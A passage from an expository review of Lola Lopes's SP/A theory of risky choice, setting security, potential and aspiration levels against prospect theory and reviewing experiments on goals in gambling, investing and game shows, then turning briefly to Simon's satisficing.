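For a cautious person who hopes to win at least $50, both factors favour the short shot. It is more secure than the long shot, and it has a 90% chance of paying at least $50, compared with 47%. The factors conflict when the prizes become losses and the person hopes to lose no more than $50. The short shot is still more secure, because it can't cost more than $130, but it keeps the loss within $50 only 10% of the time, compared with 53% for the long shot.

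A risk seeker faces the conflict with gains, because the long shot has the most potential but the safer lotteries are more likely to pay a moderate sum. With losses, the long shot has both the most potential and the best chance of a very small loss.

Lopes worked this out for all six lotteries and a sure $100. She gave the cautious person a target of winning at least $50 or losing at most $50, and the risk seeker a target of winning at least $80 or losing at most $20. She then multiplied each lottery's chance of reaching the target by a score from 0 to 1, which measured security for the cautious person and potential for the risk seeker. She chose multiplication because she assumed that people reject a lottery that does badly on either factor.

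| Lottery | Cautious person, gains | Cautious person, losses | Risk seeker, gains | Risk seeker, losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sure thing | 1.00 × 1.00 = 1.00 | 0 × 1.00 = 0 | 1.00 × 0 = 0 | 0 × 0 = 0 |
| Riskless | 1.00 × 0.83 = 0.83 | 0 × 0.58 = 0 | 0.69 × 0.42 = 0.29 | 0 × 0.17 = 0 |
| Short shot | 0.90 × 0.58 = 0.52 | 0.10 × 0.83 = 0.08 | 0.78 × 0.17 = 0.13 | 0.03 × 0.42 = 0.01 |
| Peaked | 0.90 × 0.58 = 0.52 | 0.10 × 0.58 = 0.06 | 0.74 × 0.42 = 0.31 | 0.02 × 0.42 = 0.01 |
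| Rectangular | 0.75 × 0.33 = 0.25 | 0.25 × 0.33 = 0.08 | 0.60 × 0.66 = 0.40 | 0.10 × 0.66 = 0.07 |
| Bimodal | 0.60 × 0.17 = 0.10 | 0.40 × 0.17 = 0.07 | 0.52 × 0.83 = 0.43 | 0.24 × 0.83 = 0.20 |
| Long shot | 0.47 × 0 = 0 | 0.53 × 0 = 0 | 0.47 × 1.00 = 0.47 | 0.31 × 1.00 = 0.31 |

The cautious person's scores for gains fall steadily from the sure thing to the long shot. For losses, the scores are lowest at the extremes and higher in between, because the sure loss can't meet the target and the long shot has no security. The risk seeker's scores for losses rise towards the long shot, but the scores for gains go up and down.

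The security and potential scores are hypothetical. Lopes spaced them roughly evenly by rank instead of calculating them from the curves. With a multiplication rule, the position of zero matters. Adding 1 to every security score keeps the lotteries in the same order on security, but changes the cautious person's scores for losses to 0, 0, 0.18, 0.16, 0.33, 0.47 and 0.53. The long shot becomes the favourite and the hump disappears. The prediction therefore depends on the long shot having almost no security, not just less than the other lotteries.

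### Schneider and Lopes's experiment

Schneider and Lopes (1985), in *Reflection in Preferences for Multioutcome Lotteries*, compared people with clearly different dispositions toward risk. They gave introductory psychology students five choices between a sure gain and a two-outcome gamble with the same expected value. They then selected 30 risk-averse students, who had taken the sure gain every time, and 30 risk-seeking students, who had taken it once or never. These students were shown ten options in all 45 possible pairs and chose one from each pair. The options were the six lotteries, a sure $100, and second versions of three of the lotteries (the riskless lottery, the short shot and the long shot). Each student went through the pairs three times for gains and three times for losses, making 270 choices in total.

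For gains, the risk-averse students' preferences fell almost steadily from the sure thing to the long shots. For losses, they liked the middle lotteries best and disliked the sure loss and riskless lotteries at one end and the long shots at the other. The risk-seeking students' preferences rose towards the long shots for losses but were irregular for gains. There, they liked the long shots and riskless lotteries better than the sure thing, the short shots and the peaked lottery. All four patterns resemble those in Lopes's table. The main differences were that both groups liked the riskless lottery for gains somewhat more than predicted, and the risk seekers liked the long shots for losses somewhat less than predicted.

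The experiment's stated aim was to test the "reflection effect" of prospect theory, by which people who avoid risk with gains seek it with losses. If a student's preferences reversed completely, their scores for gains and losses would have a correlation of −1. The correlation was −0.49 for the risk-averse group's average scores and +0.23 for the risk-seeking group's, and neither was statistically significant. Only 14 of the 60 students individually showed a significant reversal, and six showed a significant tendency to keep the same preferences.

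The S-shaped value function of prospect theory fitted half of the results very well. Its ranking of the lotteries correlated 0.98 with the risk-averse group's choices for gains and 0.94 with the risk-seeking group's choices for losses. For the other two sets of choices, the correlations were 0.48 and −0.19. These results suggest that an experimenter who pools the two groups could find reflection even when few individuals show it, because the risk-averse group supplies the risk aversion for gains and the risk-seeking group supplies the risk seeking for losses.

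Schneider and Lopes (1986) concluded in *Reflection in Preferences Under Risk* that theories based on weighted values are generally unable to describe such patterns. This conclusion goes further than their evidence. They tested the 1979 version of prospect theory with lotteries that had 10 to 23 outcomes. Most of these outcomes had small probabilities, which the theory overweights, so the weights could add up to more than one and raise a lottery's calculated value simply because it had more prizes. The 1992 version does not have this problem, so the experiment is weak evidence against it.

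The stakes were also tiny. Students played one gain lottery and one loss lottery for a hundredth of the stated amounts, and the experimenters made sure nobody ended up owing money. Selecting people from the two extremes makes the contrast between dispositions easier to see, but it doesn't show how well the theory describes everyone else.

Some students themselves described the conflict between the factors. Eight of the 60 reported much the same procedure for losses. They first compared the largest possible loss in each lottery, and if these were very different, they chose the lottery with the smaller maximum loss. Otherwise they chose the lottery with the best chance of losing little or nothing. This procedure fits the idea of two criteria, but it applies them in sequence, whereas Lopes's rule multiplies them.

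### The equations of SP/A theory

Lopes later gave the theory a mathematical form under the name SP/A (security, potential and aspiration). The fullest version is in Lopes and Oden's *The Role of Aspiration Level in Risky Choice* (1999), which also reports experiments comparing it with cumulative prospect theory (1992).

The SP part gives every outcome a weight that depends on its rank. Order the outcomes from worst, x₁, to best, xₙ, and let Dᵢ be the chance of getting xᵢ or more. This is called a decumulative probability, because it starts at 1 for the worst outcome and falls as the outcomes improve. A function h, with h(0) = 0 and h(1) = 1, transforms these chances, and the weight of an outcome is the drop in h from that outcome to the next better one:

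SP(X) = Σ xᵢ[h(Dᵢ) − h(Dᵢ₊₁)], with Dₙ₊₁ = 0.

If h(D) = D, each weight is the outcome's probability and SP is the expected value. If h is convex, it is steepest near D = 1 and the worst outcomes get the most weight, which represents security. If h is concave, the best outcomes get the most weight, which represents potential. The model usually uses the amounts themselves, without a utility curve. Lopes and Oden thought that utility was probably slightly concave, but that this would matter only for very large sums.

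Most people in Lopes's experiments seemed to be what she called "cautiously hopeful". They gave most attention to the worst outcomes, but a little extra to the very best ones as well. As Andersen, Harrison and colleagues (2012), in *Dual Criteria Decisions*, explain, Lopes and Oden represent this pattern by a weighted average of a convex function and a concave one. A simple example is

h(D) = 0.55D³ + 0.45[1 − (1 − D)³],

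where the first part represents security and the second potential. Take a lottery with five equally likely prizes of 0, 50, 100, 150 and 200. The table gives the weight of each prize and the resulting SP value, and for comparison adds Tversky and Kahneman's weighting function with the value they estimated for gains.

| Weighting | 0 | 50 | 100 | 150 | 200 | SP value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
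| Plain probability | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 100 |
| Security only, D³ | 0.49 | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.06 | 0.01 | 40 |
| Potential only, 1 − (1 − D)³ | 0.01 | 0.06 | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.49 | 160 |
| Cautiously hopeful | 0.27 | 0.19 | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.22 | 94 |
| Tversky and Kahneman | 0.39 | 0.13 | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.26 | 86 |

Judged on SP alone, the cautiously hopeful person takes a sure 100 in preference to this lottery.

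The A part is the chance of reaching the aspiration level, P(X ≥ t). In a more general version, each prize xₖ, with probability pₖ, gets a number ηₖ between 0 and 1 for how far it satisfies the person's aspiration, and

A(X) = Σ ηₖpₖ.

If ηₖ is 0 below the target t and 1 at or above it, A is again the chance of reaching t. If ηₖ rises gradually, A is the chance of meeting an uncertain target. In both cases A alone is consistent with expected utility, so any conflict with the axioms must come from SP or from how the theory combines SP and A.

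Lopes deliberately left open how the two parts combine. In 1995 she suggested a weighted average or a product, but noted that either would give each gamble a single number and so could not account for people who prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. If we multiply the two parts, the cautiously hopeful person's choice depends on the target. With a target of 50, the sure 100 scores 100 × 1 = 100 and the lottery scores 94 × 0.8 = 75, so the person chooses the sure 100. With a target of 150, the sure 100 scores 100 × 0 = 0 and the lottery scores 94 × 0.4 = 38, so the person chooses the lottery.

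How the parts are combined also determines whether the theory departs from expected utility. If h(D) = D and the parts are added, the result is expected value plus a bonus for success, which satisfies all the axioms. Multiplying them violates independence even when h(D) = D. With a target of 100, a 50% chance of 400 scores 200 × 0.5 = 100 and a 90% chance of 110 scores 99 × 0.9 ≈ 89, so the first gamble is preferred. If a coin toss decides whether the person gets the chosen gamble or a sure 99, the scores become 149.5 × 0.25 ≈ 37 and 99 × 0.45 ≈ 45, so the preference reverses.

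Two later versions combine SP and A differently. Andersen and colleagues treat each choice as coming from SP with some probability and from A otherwise, and estimate that probability from the choices of television game-show contestants. *Hope, Fear, and Aspiration* (He, 2010) presents a model, developed with Xunyu Zhou, in which investors maximise the SP part, with a utility curve added, among portfolios that reach the aspiration level with at least a set probability. This is Telser's safety-first rule with that objective in place of the mean. In this model, investors who are fearful enough guarantee themselves a minimum payoff, and a higher aspiration level makes their best portfolio more like a lottery ticket.

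### Prospect theory and shifting attention

The last two rows of the weighting table look alike because cumulative prospect theory also weights outcomes by rank and gives the extremes more weight than the middle. Rieger (2010) shows in *SP/A and CPT* that the two theories are mathematically very similar in a suitable framework, although their psychological foundations are very different. Kahneman and Tversky explain the weights by how people perceive probabilities, while Lopes explains them by what people hope for and fear.

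The theories differ more in how they handle losses. In prospect theory, the reference point is part of the value function, and a person gambles to avoid a sure loss partly because the curve is convex below that point. In SP/A theory, a cautious person stays cautious about losses and gambles only if the safe option can't meet the target. This is why a cautious person in Lopes's table rejects a sure loss of $100 but also rejects the long shot.

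Mellers and Yin (2023), in *Reference Point Theory*, class both SP/A and prospect theory as accounts that take the status quo as the reference point. But prospect theory allows other reference points, and *Aspirations as reference points* cites research in which people's goals serve as one. The theories are then harder to tell apart, because if the goal is 100, an outcome of 90 is a loss in prospect theory and a failure to reach the aspiration level in SP/A.

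Cumulative prospect theory and SP/A theory still differ on near misses. With Tversky and Kahneman's estimates and a reference point of 100, raising a prize from 99 to 100 closes less than 2% of the gap in value between 0 and 100. In SP/A theory with a sharp target of 100, the same increase adds the prize's whole probability to A, because the prize now meets the target. If ηₖ rises gradually around the target, most of this difference disappears too.

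James March and Zur Shapira, who studied how managers think about risk, used two levels differently. Ross (2021), in *Aspirations or survival*, describes their idea as adding a survival point to the usual aspiration level. A manager's attention shifts between the two, and willingness to take risks depends on which one the manager is focused on and how the firm's resources compare with it. Suppose a firm has reserves of 100, will close if they fall below 80, and hopes to reach 150. Carrying on as usual will bring it to 110, while a new venture will bring it to either 160 or 60, with equal probability. A manager focused on survival rejects the venture because it has a 50% chance of closing the firm, while one focused on the aspiration level accepts it because only the venture can bring the firm to 150.

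Lopes holds that both considerations enter every choice and that differences between people come largely from lasting dispositions. In March and Shapira's account, the same manager with the same reserves can make opposite choices on different days, depending on what the manager is attending to. An observer needs to know this to predict the choice, and it is at least as hard to find out as a target.

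### Can the theory be wrong?

Lopes criticised expected-utility theorists for bending the utility curve near a target whenever the standard curve didn't fit, because such a bend can explain anything after the event. The same objection applies to her aspiration levels. She chose the targets in her table because they agreed with intuition, and she published the table a year after Schneider and Lopes had reported their results. If the cautious person hopes to lose no more than $100, instead of $50, the prediction changes. The sure loss then scores 1 and the next best option, the riskless lottery, scores 0.39, so the theory predicts caution with losses as well as gains. How to combine SP and A is also an open question, which gives a theorist still more freedom.

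The best of several replies concerns the first factor. Schneider and Lopes classified their students using a separate questionnaire, which contained no losses, before seeing any of the choices the theory had to explain. The theory rules out some behaviour even if the target can be chosen freely. A security-minded person whose target is $115 or less should never prefer the long shot to the short shot for gains, because the long shot is worse on both factors.

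The targets need independent evidence. Lopes had her graduate students write down their reasons as they made each choice, and subject 7's comments suggest particular targets. But people may invent a target to justify a choice they have already made, and Lopes conceded that her experiments couldn't show how much this distorts the reasons people give.

A better method is for the experimenter to set the target. Schneider, in *Risk Preference and Aspiration Level*, did this with 89 people choosing among six lotteries. In one condition, anyone who averaged at least $80 in hypothetical winnings over three of their preferred lotteries received a real $2. In another, only the two people with the largest winnings received prizes, of $15 and $5. Slightly more than half of the subjects responded strongly, becoming more cautious in the first condition and risk-seeking in the second, while the rest did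 not respond.

The theory failed this test for nearly half of the subjects. The others behaved as it predicts, but so would a person trying to maximise expected earnings, who should also play safe when $80 is enough and take long shots when only the top two win. The experiment therefore shows that many people adjust their risk taking to a target that pays, but not that they care about reaching a target for its own sake, which is the claim that distinguishes SP/A theory from an explanation based on money alone.

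## What experiments show about goals in risky choice

Schneider paid people for reaching $80, so even those who cared only about money had a reason to aim for it. Other researchers have set a goal without paying anyone to reach it, or have set no goal and looked for signs of one in people's choices. Experiments that set no goal are the harder test of Lopes's theory, because if people aim at a level only when somebody sets it for them, aspiration levels explain little about how they handle their own money.

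### Moving gambles across zero

In their 1980 experiments, Payne and colleagues assumed that most people treat breaking even as a target. They constructed pairs of three-outcome gambles with an expected value of zero. They then either added the same sum to every outcome of both gambles or subtracted it.

| Shift | Wide gamble (chances 50%, 10%, 40%) | Narrow gamble (chances 30%, 40%, 30%) | Chance of a gain, wide | Chance of a gain, narrow |
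|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40, 0, −50 | 20, 0, −20 | 50% | 30% |
| Up by 30 | 70, 30, −20 | 50, 30, 10 | 60% | 100% |
| Down by 30 | 10, −30, −80 | −10, −30, −50 | 50% | 0% |

The shift does not change the spread of each gamble or the difference between their averages, so an investor who looks only at mean and variance makes the same choice in every row. A person whose utility function is concave throughout always takes the narrow gamble. Someone who wants to end with a gain takes the narrow gamble after the upward shift and the wide one after the downward shift.

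Thirty students at Duke University chose between paired gambles with hypothetical amounts of $8 to $86. They took the gamble with the wider range of outcomes 23% of the time when $26 or $30 was added to every outcome, and 67% of the time when the same amount was subtracted. Their preferences hardly changed in pairs where the gambles still had outcomes on both sides of zero after the shift. If the extra money had simply made the students more or less willing to take risks, their preferences should have changed in those pairs too.

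In the first experiment, the gamble whose outcomes all rose above zero after the upward shift also had the smaller variance. A second experiment, with 42 students, included a pair in which that gamble had the larger variance. Students chose it about as often as they did in a pair of the original kind: 90% versus 86% after the upward shift, and 12% versus 14% after the downward shift.

The researchers then gave 12 of the first experiment's pairs to 84 managers in European firms, about half of them vice-presidents or above. They multiplied the amounts by 100,000 and told the managers that their decisions would be judged against a return of zero. The managers took the wide gamble 35% of the time after the upward shift and 66% after the downward one. Stating the target did not produce a bigger effect than leaving it unstated, although the larger sums may have made the managers more careful.

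Ten of the students in the first experiment thought aloud as they chose. Most of them quickly noticed whether a gamble could only win or only lose, but they also compared amounts. Payne and colleagues suggest that people first check whether one option is certain to reach or certain to miss the target, and weigh amounts against probabilities only if that check does not decide the choice. Some of Schneider and Lopes's students described a similar procedure, in which they considered the second criterion only if the options did not differ greatly on the first.

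These experiments are strong evidence against a utility function that is concave everywhere. Payne and colleagues calculate that only 24% of matched pairs of answers fitted one. But prospect theory also predicts most of the switching, because its value curve changes shape at the reference point. The experiments show that zero matters, but not whether people care about crossing it or about how far above or below it they land.

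### Riskier choices without rosier judgements

In *Risk Perception and Acceptance* (2006), Joanna Sokołowska tested whether a high target makes people take risks by making the risks look smaller. In two experiments, 305 university students compared pairs of risky projects after hearing what return they had to achieve. Each student worked with two different targets in one experiment, and each group had its own target in the other. The target changed which project the students preferred, but not which one they considered riskier.

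Sokołowska, Ducal and Chlebowska (2012), in *Aspiracje a ocena ryzyka i wybór*, repeated the test with more natural decisions. They asked 72 male employees of a high-tech company to imagine investing 100,000 złoty in shares. Half needed a 10% return to pay for an attractive holiday abroad, and half needed 20%. The men saw only graphs of past prices, one steady and two more erratic.

With the 10% target, 42% of the men preferred the most erratic share to the steady one, compared with 67% with the 20% target. Yet the two groups rated the risks almost identically. On a scale from 0 to 7, the steady share averaged 1.4 in one group and 1.7 in the other, and the most erratic share averaged 5.0 in both. The difference in choices amounts to nine people, so its size is uncertain. The men were not given any probabilities, so the result provides little evidence about whether they estimated their chance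 of reaching 20%.

The second group was 93 bridge players from regional and national tournaments. They imagined being halfway through a knockout match, some 35 points ahead and others 35 behind. For each of six deals, they chose between a contract that experts thought was certain to succeed and a harder one that would score more.

| Deal | Experts' estimate of success with the harder contract | Players ahead who chose the safe contract | Players behind who chose the safe contract |
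|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 95% | 69% |
| 2 | 25% | 42% | 28% |
| 3 | 50% | 79% | 56% |
| 4 | 20% | 54% | 31% |
| 5 | 50% | 21% | 17% |
| 6 | 75% | 12% | 5% |

On every deal, the players who were behind chose the harder contract more often, though the difference was statistically significant only for deals 1, 3 and 4. This makes sense in a knockout match without any special psychology, because a team that loses by one point is eliminated just like a team that loses by 50. More surprisingly, many of the players who were behind still took the safe contract on the first deal, although the remaining deals would have given them other chances to catch up.

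On five of the six deals, players who were ahead and players who were behind gave similar estimates of their chance of success. These estimates are weaker evidence than the ratings of the shares, because each player gave one only for the contract they had chosen.

Sokołowska and colleagues also report an earlier experiment by Chip Heath, Richard Larrick and George Wu. The proportion of people who preferred a gamble to a sure payment rose from 24% to 47% when they had a specific goal that the sure payment could not reach, about the same increase as in the share experiment. A stated goal therefore changes the choices of perhaps a quarter of people in tasks like these. Many others would have chosen the same option anyway or ignore the goal. Schneider's subjects were similarly divided.

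### One goal, six bets

Single choices cannot show what happens to a goal as the chances of reaching it change. For *Aspirations as reference points*, Arvid Hoffmann, Sam Henry and Nikos Kalogeras had Dutch students imagine taking €100 to a casino and making six bets. Each student first stated how much they wanted to have at the end. Before each bet they could choose among three slot machines or sit out:

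- The riskiest machine won or lost €40, each with a 45% chance, and otherwise paid nothing.
- The middle machine won €30 with a 50% chance and lost €30 with a 40% chance.
- The mildest machine won €15 with a 60% chance and lost €15 with a 30% chance.
- A student who sat out received €3 from their parents.

The researchers promised to pay five students, drawn at random, whatever they had at the end. The least risky machine had the highest expected value, €4.50, compared with €3 for the middle machine and €0 for the riskiest. A student who chose a riskier machine therefore accepted a lower average payoff for a chance of a bigger win.

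The analysis covers 172 of the 217 students. The researchers left out 32 who misjudged which machine was riskier and 13 who did not aim for more than €100. The table shows the proportion who chose one of the two riskier machines, grouped by how much money they had at the time.

| Bet | Less than the starting €100 | Between €100 and their goal | Above their goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second | 68% | 64% | 25% |
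| Third | 54% | 65% | 43% |
| Fourth | 68% | 67% | 25% |
| Fifth | 71% | 56% | 36% |
| Sixth | 83% | 64% | 20% |

Students who had passed their goal mostly played safe, though only four had passed it by the second bet. Students with less than €100 and those between €100 and their goal took about the same amount of risk at first, as if both groups saw themselves as falling short. By the last bet, those with less than €100 were taking clearly more risk. The researchers conclude that the goal was the main reference point early on and that the starting €100 became important later.

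The table supports the second half of that conclusion better than it supports the idea that the goal faded. The middle group took as many risks on the last bet as on the second. The students with less than €100 did change their behaviour, apparently because they were running out of chances to get their money back.

Some students in the middle group could no longer reach their goal even by winning every remaining bet on the riskiest machine. On the fourth and fifth bets, these students took more risk than students whose goals were still possible, although the researchers had expected them to settle for protecting their €100. The probability-of-target rule favours neither behaviour, since every option left these students with zero chance of reaching their goal.

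The researchers suggest that these students were disappointed or had stopped caring. But the students chose their own goals, and those who enjoyed risk may have set higher ones, which would have gone out of reach more often. Some of the difference between students with reachable and unreachable goals may therefore come from how much they already liked risk. An experimenter would have to assign the goals at random to rule this out.

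Students who had lost twice in a row made less risky bets next, whereas a threshold model predicts more risk-taking as someone falls further behind. The losses may have made them more cautious, like the rats and monkeys that abandon a risky choice after a loss. However, the riskier machines also lost more often, so the students with two losses included many who had been betting unusually boldly, and some return to less risky bets was likely anyway.

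### The overall chance of winning

If people have a goal of their own, the most obvious candidate is to avoid a loss. This suggests a simple rule of thumb: compare how likely each gamble is to win or lose, and pay less attention to the amounts. Suppose a gamble has five equally likely results of 80, 40, 0, −20 and −60, and its owner may add 10 to one of them. Any addition raises the expected value by 2, but only adding to the 0 raises the chance of winning, from 40% to 60%, so someone who uses the rule adds the money there.

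People may favour gambles with a higher overall chance of winning because they want to win, or because comparing gambles this way saves effort. A choice between two five-outcome gambles involves 20 numbers. *Do people care about loss probabilities?* (Zeisberger, 2022) cites work by Vinod Venkatraman and colleagues, among others, indicating that complicated choices encourage people to focus on the overall chance of winning or losing. If they do so to save effort, the preference should weaken when the gambles are simpler.

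Zeisberger therefore used gambles with four equally likely outcomes. In the main task, 141 students chose between gamble L, which lost money one time in four, and gamble H, which lost money three times in four. Most of H's losses were tiny, and H had a higher expected value and a slightly lower variance. In two further tasks, Zeisberger changed the middle outcomes so that both gambles were equally likely to lose money.

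| Task | Results of L (euros) | Results of H (euros) | Chance of a loss | Chose L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main | −45, 0.50, 1, 52 | −40, −1, −0.50, 56 | L 25%, H 75% | 68.8% |
| Middle results lowered | −45, −1, −0.50, 52 | −40, −2, −6, 56 | 75% for both | 41.8% |
| Middle results raised | −45, 2, 6, 52 | −40, 0.50, 1, 56 | 25% for both | 51.1% |

A clear majority of students chose L, the option with the lower expected value, only when it was less likely than H to lose money. The two additional tasks strengthen this result. H's lead in expected value fell from €1.50 to about €0.63 in these tasks, which should have made L more attractive to students who were weighing the amounts, but fewer chose it.

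Prospect theory with Tversky and Kahneman's estimates favours H in all three tasks, however strong the loss aversion. A much more sharply curved value function can favour L in the main task, but it also favours L when the middle results are lower, and most students chose H in that case. Zeisberger concludes that the value function jumps at zero, as in Diecidue and van de Ven's model of a bonus for success, instead of having the kink that prospect theory puts there.

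The preference for L persisted with practice. Another 47 students chose between similar gambles 50 times, with small stakes and full information, and took L 74% of the time in the first ten rounds and 73% in the last ten. When 54 students had to discover the results by playing, L's share of choices rose from 53% to 62%, although the 62% could be due to chance.

In another experiment, 74 students each saw only one gamble and decided how much of their money to put into it over 25 rounds. By the last ten rounds, students with L were investing 68% of their money and students with H 38%. This preference for L was expensive, because for someone who invests everything in every round, the final result of H stochastically dominates that of L.

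A week later, Zeisberger asked these students what 20 Swiss francs would grow to, on average, if they had invested everything for 25 rounds. The median answers were 24.5 francs for L and 23.0 for H, but the correct figures were 22.0 and 29.9. Many students seem to have assumed that a gamble that wins often also pays well. To that extent, they misjudged the returns rather than knowingly giving up money to avoid losses. This mistake may not be the whole explanation, though. When Zeisberger repeated the experiment with graphs and told students the expected return for a single round, the gap shrank by about a third, to 61% against 41%.

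### Looking for a jump in prices

In 2015, Diecidue, Levy and van de Ven looked for the same jump and did not find it. Their method relies on the fact that a jump stays the same size however small the step across it, while the effect of a curve or kink shrinks with the step.

Suppose a person values money at face value but adds a bonus worth 10 to any result of zero or more. A gamble pays 100 or −0.01, each with a 50% chance. Its expected utility is half of 110 minus half of 0.01, or about 55, which is also the utility of a sure 45. If the −0.01 becomes 0.01, both results earn the bonus, so the expected utility rises to about 60 and the person values the gamble at a sure 50. Raising one result by 0.02 has therefore raised the gamble's price by about 5. Without the bonus, the price would rise by 0.01, and under prospect theory it would also rise by very little.

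Diecidue and colleagues used this discontinuity in two experiments. They varied the number of outcomes and used both round and awkward probabilities, so that people who use the heuristic only in complicated choices would have a chance to do so. They found no support for an aspiration level at zero with either simple or complicated lotteries. The overall results fitted prospect theory, but would also fit a population in which people have different aspiration levels.

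Differences between people's targets would reconcile some of the findings. If one person's target is zero, another's is 20 and a third's is 50, no single jump stands out in the average. Even so, Zeisberger's results require a fair number of people to have a target near zero. The same students did all three tasks, and the proportion choosing L fell by 27 percentage points when the middle outcomes were lowered, so at least 27% of the students must have changed their choice.

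The results may also conflict because people had to give different kinds of answers. In the 2015 task, as Zeisberger describes it, people stated the sure sum that was worth as much to them as a gamble. Someone pricing a gamble has to think in amounts of money, while someone choosing between two gambles can easily count which has more losses. If the jump appears in choices but not in prices, it comes from how people compare options and not from a fixed utility function. Zeisberger's students who saw a single gamble are hard to explain this way, because they had nothing to compare it with and also answered with an amount. However, these were the students who misjudged what the gambles would earn.

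Researchers also disagree about whether people treat an experimental "loss" as a loss. In *Cumulative Prospect Theory in the Laboratory*, Harrison and Swarthout (2016) gave 177 undergraduates and 94 MBA students 100 choices each, some with an initial sum from which the students could lose money. Most seemed to subtract the loss from that sum and consider only what they would take home. For them, losing €1 out of €50 is the same as receiving €49, and the point where gains become losses has no special importance. Zeisberger's students also started with €50, yet many changed their choices at that point. Harrison and Swarthout estimated which theory best described all of a person's choices, whereas Zeisberger designed the gambles to make small losses matter. An effect confined to choices like Zeisberger's could therefore have little influence on Harrison and Swarthout's estimates.

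### Investors with losses to recover

For shareholders, the price they paid is a natural target, and some evidence suggests that it affects how much they are willing to pay for risky shares. Volatile shares have often earned less than stable ones, although standard finance theory predicts that they earn more on average because investors demand compensation for risk. Bakó and Neszveda (2024), in *An aspirational perspective on the negative risk-return relationship*, cite two studies that found this pattern mainly among shares whose owners were holding them at a loss.

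In the usual explanation, which comes from prospect theory, owners whose shares have fallen below the purchase price seek risk, so they pay too much for volatile shares, which then earn less. Bakó and Neszveda point out that this follows directly only if every possible outcome is a loss. They compare two shares that each lose 0.8 on average. One has a 90% chance of losing 2 and a 10% chance of gaining 10. The other is more volatile, with a 90% chance of losing 3 and a 10% chance of gaining 19. With Tversky and Kahneman's curvature, and ignoring loss aversion and probability weighting, the first is worth −0.90 and the second −1.03, so the owner prefers the less volatile share.

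Bakó and Neszveda use expected utility with a fixed penalty for missing an aspiration level. In their model, investors demand a higher return from a share that is more likely to miss that level. If returns are symmetric around their average, investors therefore accept a lower return from a volatile share when the average is below the aspiration level, and demand a higher one when it is above.

The model fits the broad pattern but fails on the researchers' own example. Both shares have a 90% chance of finishing below zero, so with a target of zero they carry the same penalty, and a concave utility function again favours the steadier one. Share prices also can't show what investors are aiming for. The researchers mention that overconfidence might also lead people to overpay for volatile shares. Professional investors might otherwise correct the prices, but their employers often set them the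 target of beating a market index.

### Do two criteria describe choices better than one?

According to SP/A theory, people have targets and also judge security and potential separately. Lopes and Oden tested the theory in *The role of aspiration level in risky choice* by fitting it and cumulative prospect theory to the same choices from two experiments. SP/A theory did better in the six-parameter comparison for the first experiment.

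Doing better than cumulative prospect theory may not be a demanding test. Harrison and Swarthout found that rank-dependent utility described their students' choices better than cumulative prospect theory did. Rank-dependent utility combines a utility curve with weights that depend on the rank of each outcome, much like the SP part of Lopes's theory, but has no reference point or target. Evidence that aspirations matter would require SP/A theory to describe choices better than its SP part alone.

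Andersen and colleagues made that comparison with the British version of the television game *Deal or No Deal*. A contestant owns one of 22 sealed boxes, which contain prizes from 1p to £250,000. In each round the contestant opens some of the other boxes, ruling out the prizes inside them, and then a "banker" offers to buy the contestant's own box. Accepting ends the game. The data cover 2,317 choices by 461 contestants, who won an average of £17,737, so the stakes were far higher than in a laboratory.

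The offers rise from about 15% of the average value of the unopened boxes in the first round to about 73% in the sixth. A cautious contestant can therefore sensibly refuse a poor early offer in the hope of a better one. To allow for this, the researchers simulated how the rest of the game might go after each refusal.

They then used a mixture model, which treats each choice as the product of one of two processes. For any trial set of parameters, the calculation has four steps:

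1. Use security and potential alone to value both the offer and continuing, and turn the difference into a probability of accepting. The probability is not 0 or 1, because people make errors.
2. Do the same using only the aspiration criterion.
3. Average the two probabilities, giving the first a weight π and the second a weight 1 − π.
4. Calculate how probable the contestants' actual choices would be, and adjust π and the other parameters until this probability is as high as possible.

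For example, suppose a contestant would accept an offer with probability 0.8 when thinking about security and potential, and 0.3 when thinking about aspirations. If π, the weight on security and potential, is 0.35, the overall probability of accepting is 0.35 × 0.8 + 0.65 × 0.3 = 0.475.

The researchers estimated π, the weight on security and potential, at 0.35 (95% confidence interval 0.30 to 0.40), which leaves 0.65 for aspirations. If only security and potential had mattered, π would have been 1. When the researchers added ordinary expected-utility maximisation as a third process, it accounted for only 6.3% of the choices.

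The apparently strong support these figures give Lopes depends on what the researchers counted as aspiration. They gave each prize a number between 0 and 1 for how well it satisfied the contestants' aspirations, using a flexible three-parameter function that rose with the prize. The function could have jumped at a sharp target of, say, £25,000, but it rose gradually and was concave, reaching one half at about £44,000. The researchers acknowledge that £44,000 seems optimistic, since half the contestants won £13,000 or less.

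Taken alone, however, this criterion is a form of expected utility, and a risk-averse person would have a concave curve even without a goal. The rest of the model used a power utility function with a single curvature parameter. The aspiration criterion may therefore have received so much weight because its curve was flexible enough to fit choices that the power function could not. The 6.3% figure has the same weakness, because the researchers also restricted expected utility to a power function.

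The gradual curve could also come from averaging over contestants with different targets. If some want £10,000 for a car and others £100,000 towards a house, each contestant's curve has a sharp step, but the average is smooth. These explanations are hard to separate because each contestant made only about five choices. The weight of 0.35 does not establish Lopes's view that each person uses both criteria, because a group in which some contestants think only about security and potential and others only about aspirations could produce a similar figure.

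A fairer test would give expected utility an equally flexible curve and then check whether adding a step improves the predictions. It would also need many choices from each person, with prizes just above and just below a goal the person had named beforehand. Diecidue and colleagues looked for a step at zero, a level they had chosen for everyone, and Hoffmann and colleagues recorded personal goals but did not place prizes close to them.

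## Satisficing, and why a limited goal may not limit an agent

In most of these experiments, people saw all their options at once. Someone selling a house has a harder problem, because offers arrive one at a time and each may lapse before the next comes. Simon thought people in this position use an aspiration level to decide when to stop looking, and in 1956 he named the procedure satisficing. It also appeals to some designers of artificial agents, because a machine that stops at "good enough" seems safer than one that always looks for more.

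### Stopping at the first acceptable option

Artinger, Gigerenzer and Jacobs (2022), in *Satisficing*, summarise Simon's procedure in three steps:

1. Set an aspiration level.
2. Examine options one after another and take the first that meets the level.
3. If none meets it within a fixed period, change the level and return to step 2.

In Simon's account, the aspiration level rises when acceptable options are easy to find and falls when they are scarce, though a persistent person may keep the level and widen the search instead. Each attribute can also have its own level, so a home buyer can insist on three bedrooms and a maximum price without deciding how much a bedroom is worth.

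Artinger and Gigerenzer found in 2016 that nearly all the used-car dealers they studied started with a high price, waited a fixed time, and then cut the price, usually by a set amount, until the car sold. Two almost identical cars on the same lot could have different prices because one had been there longer.

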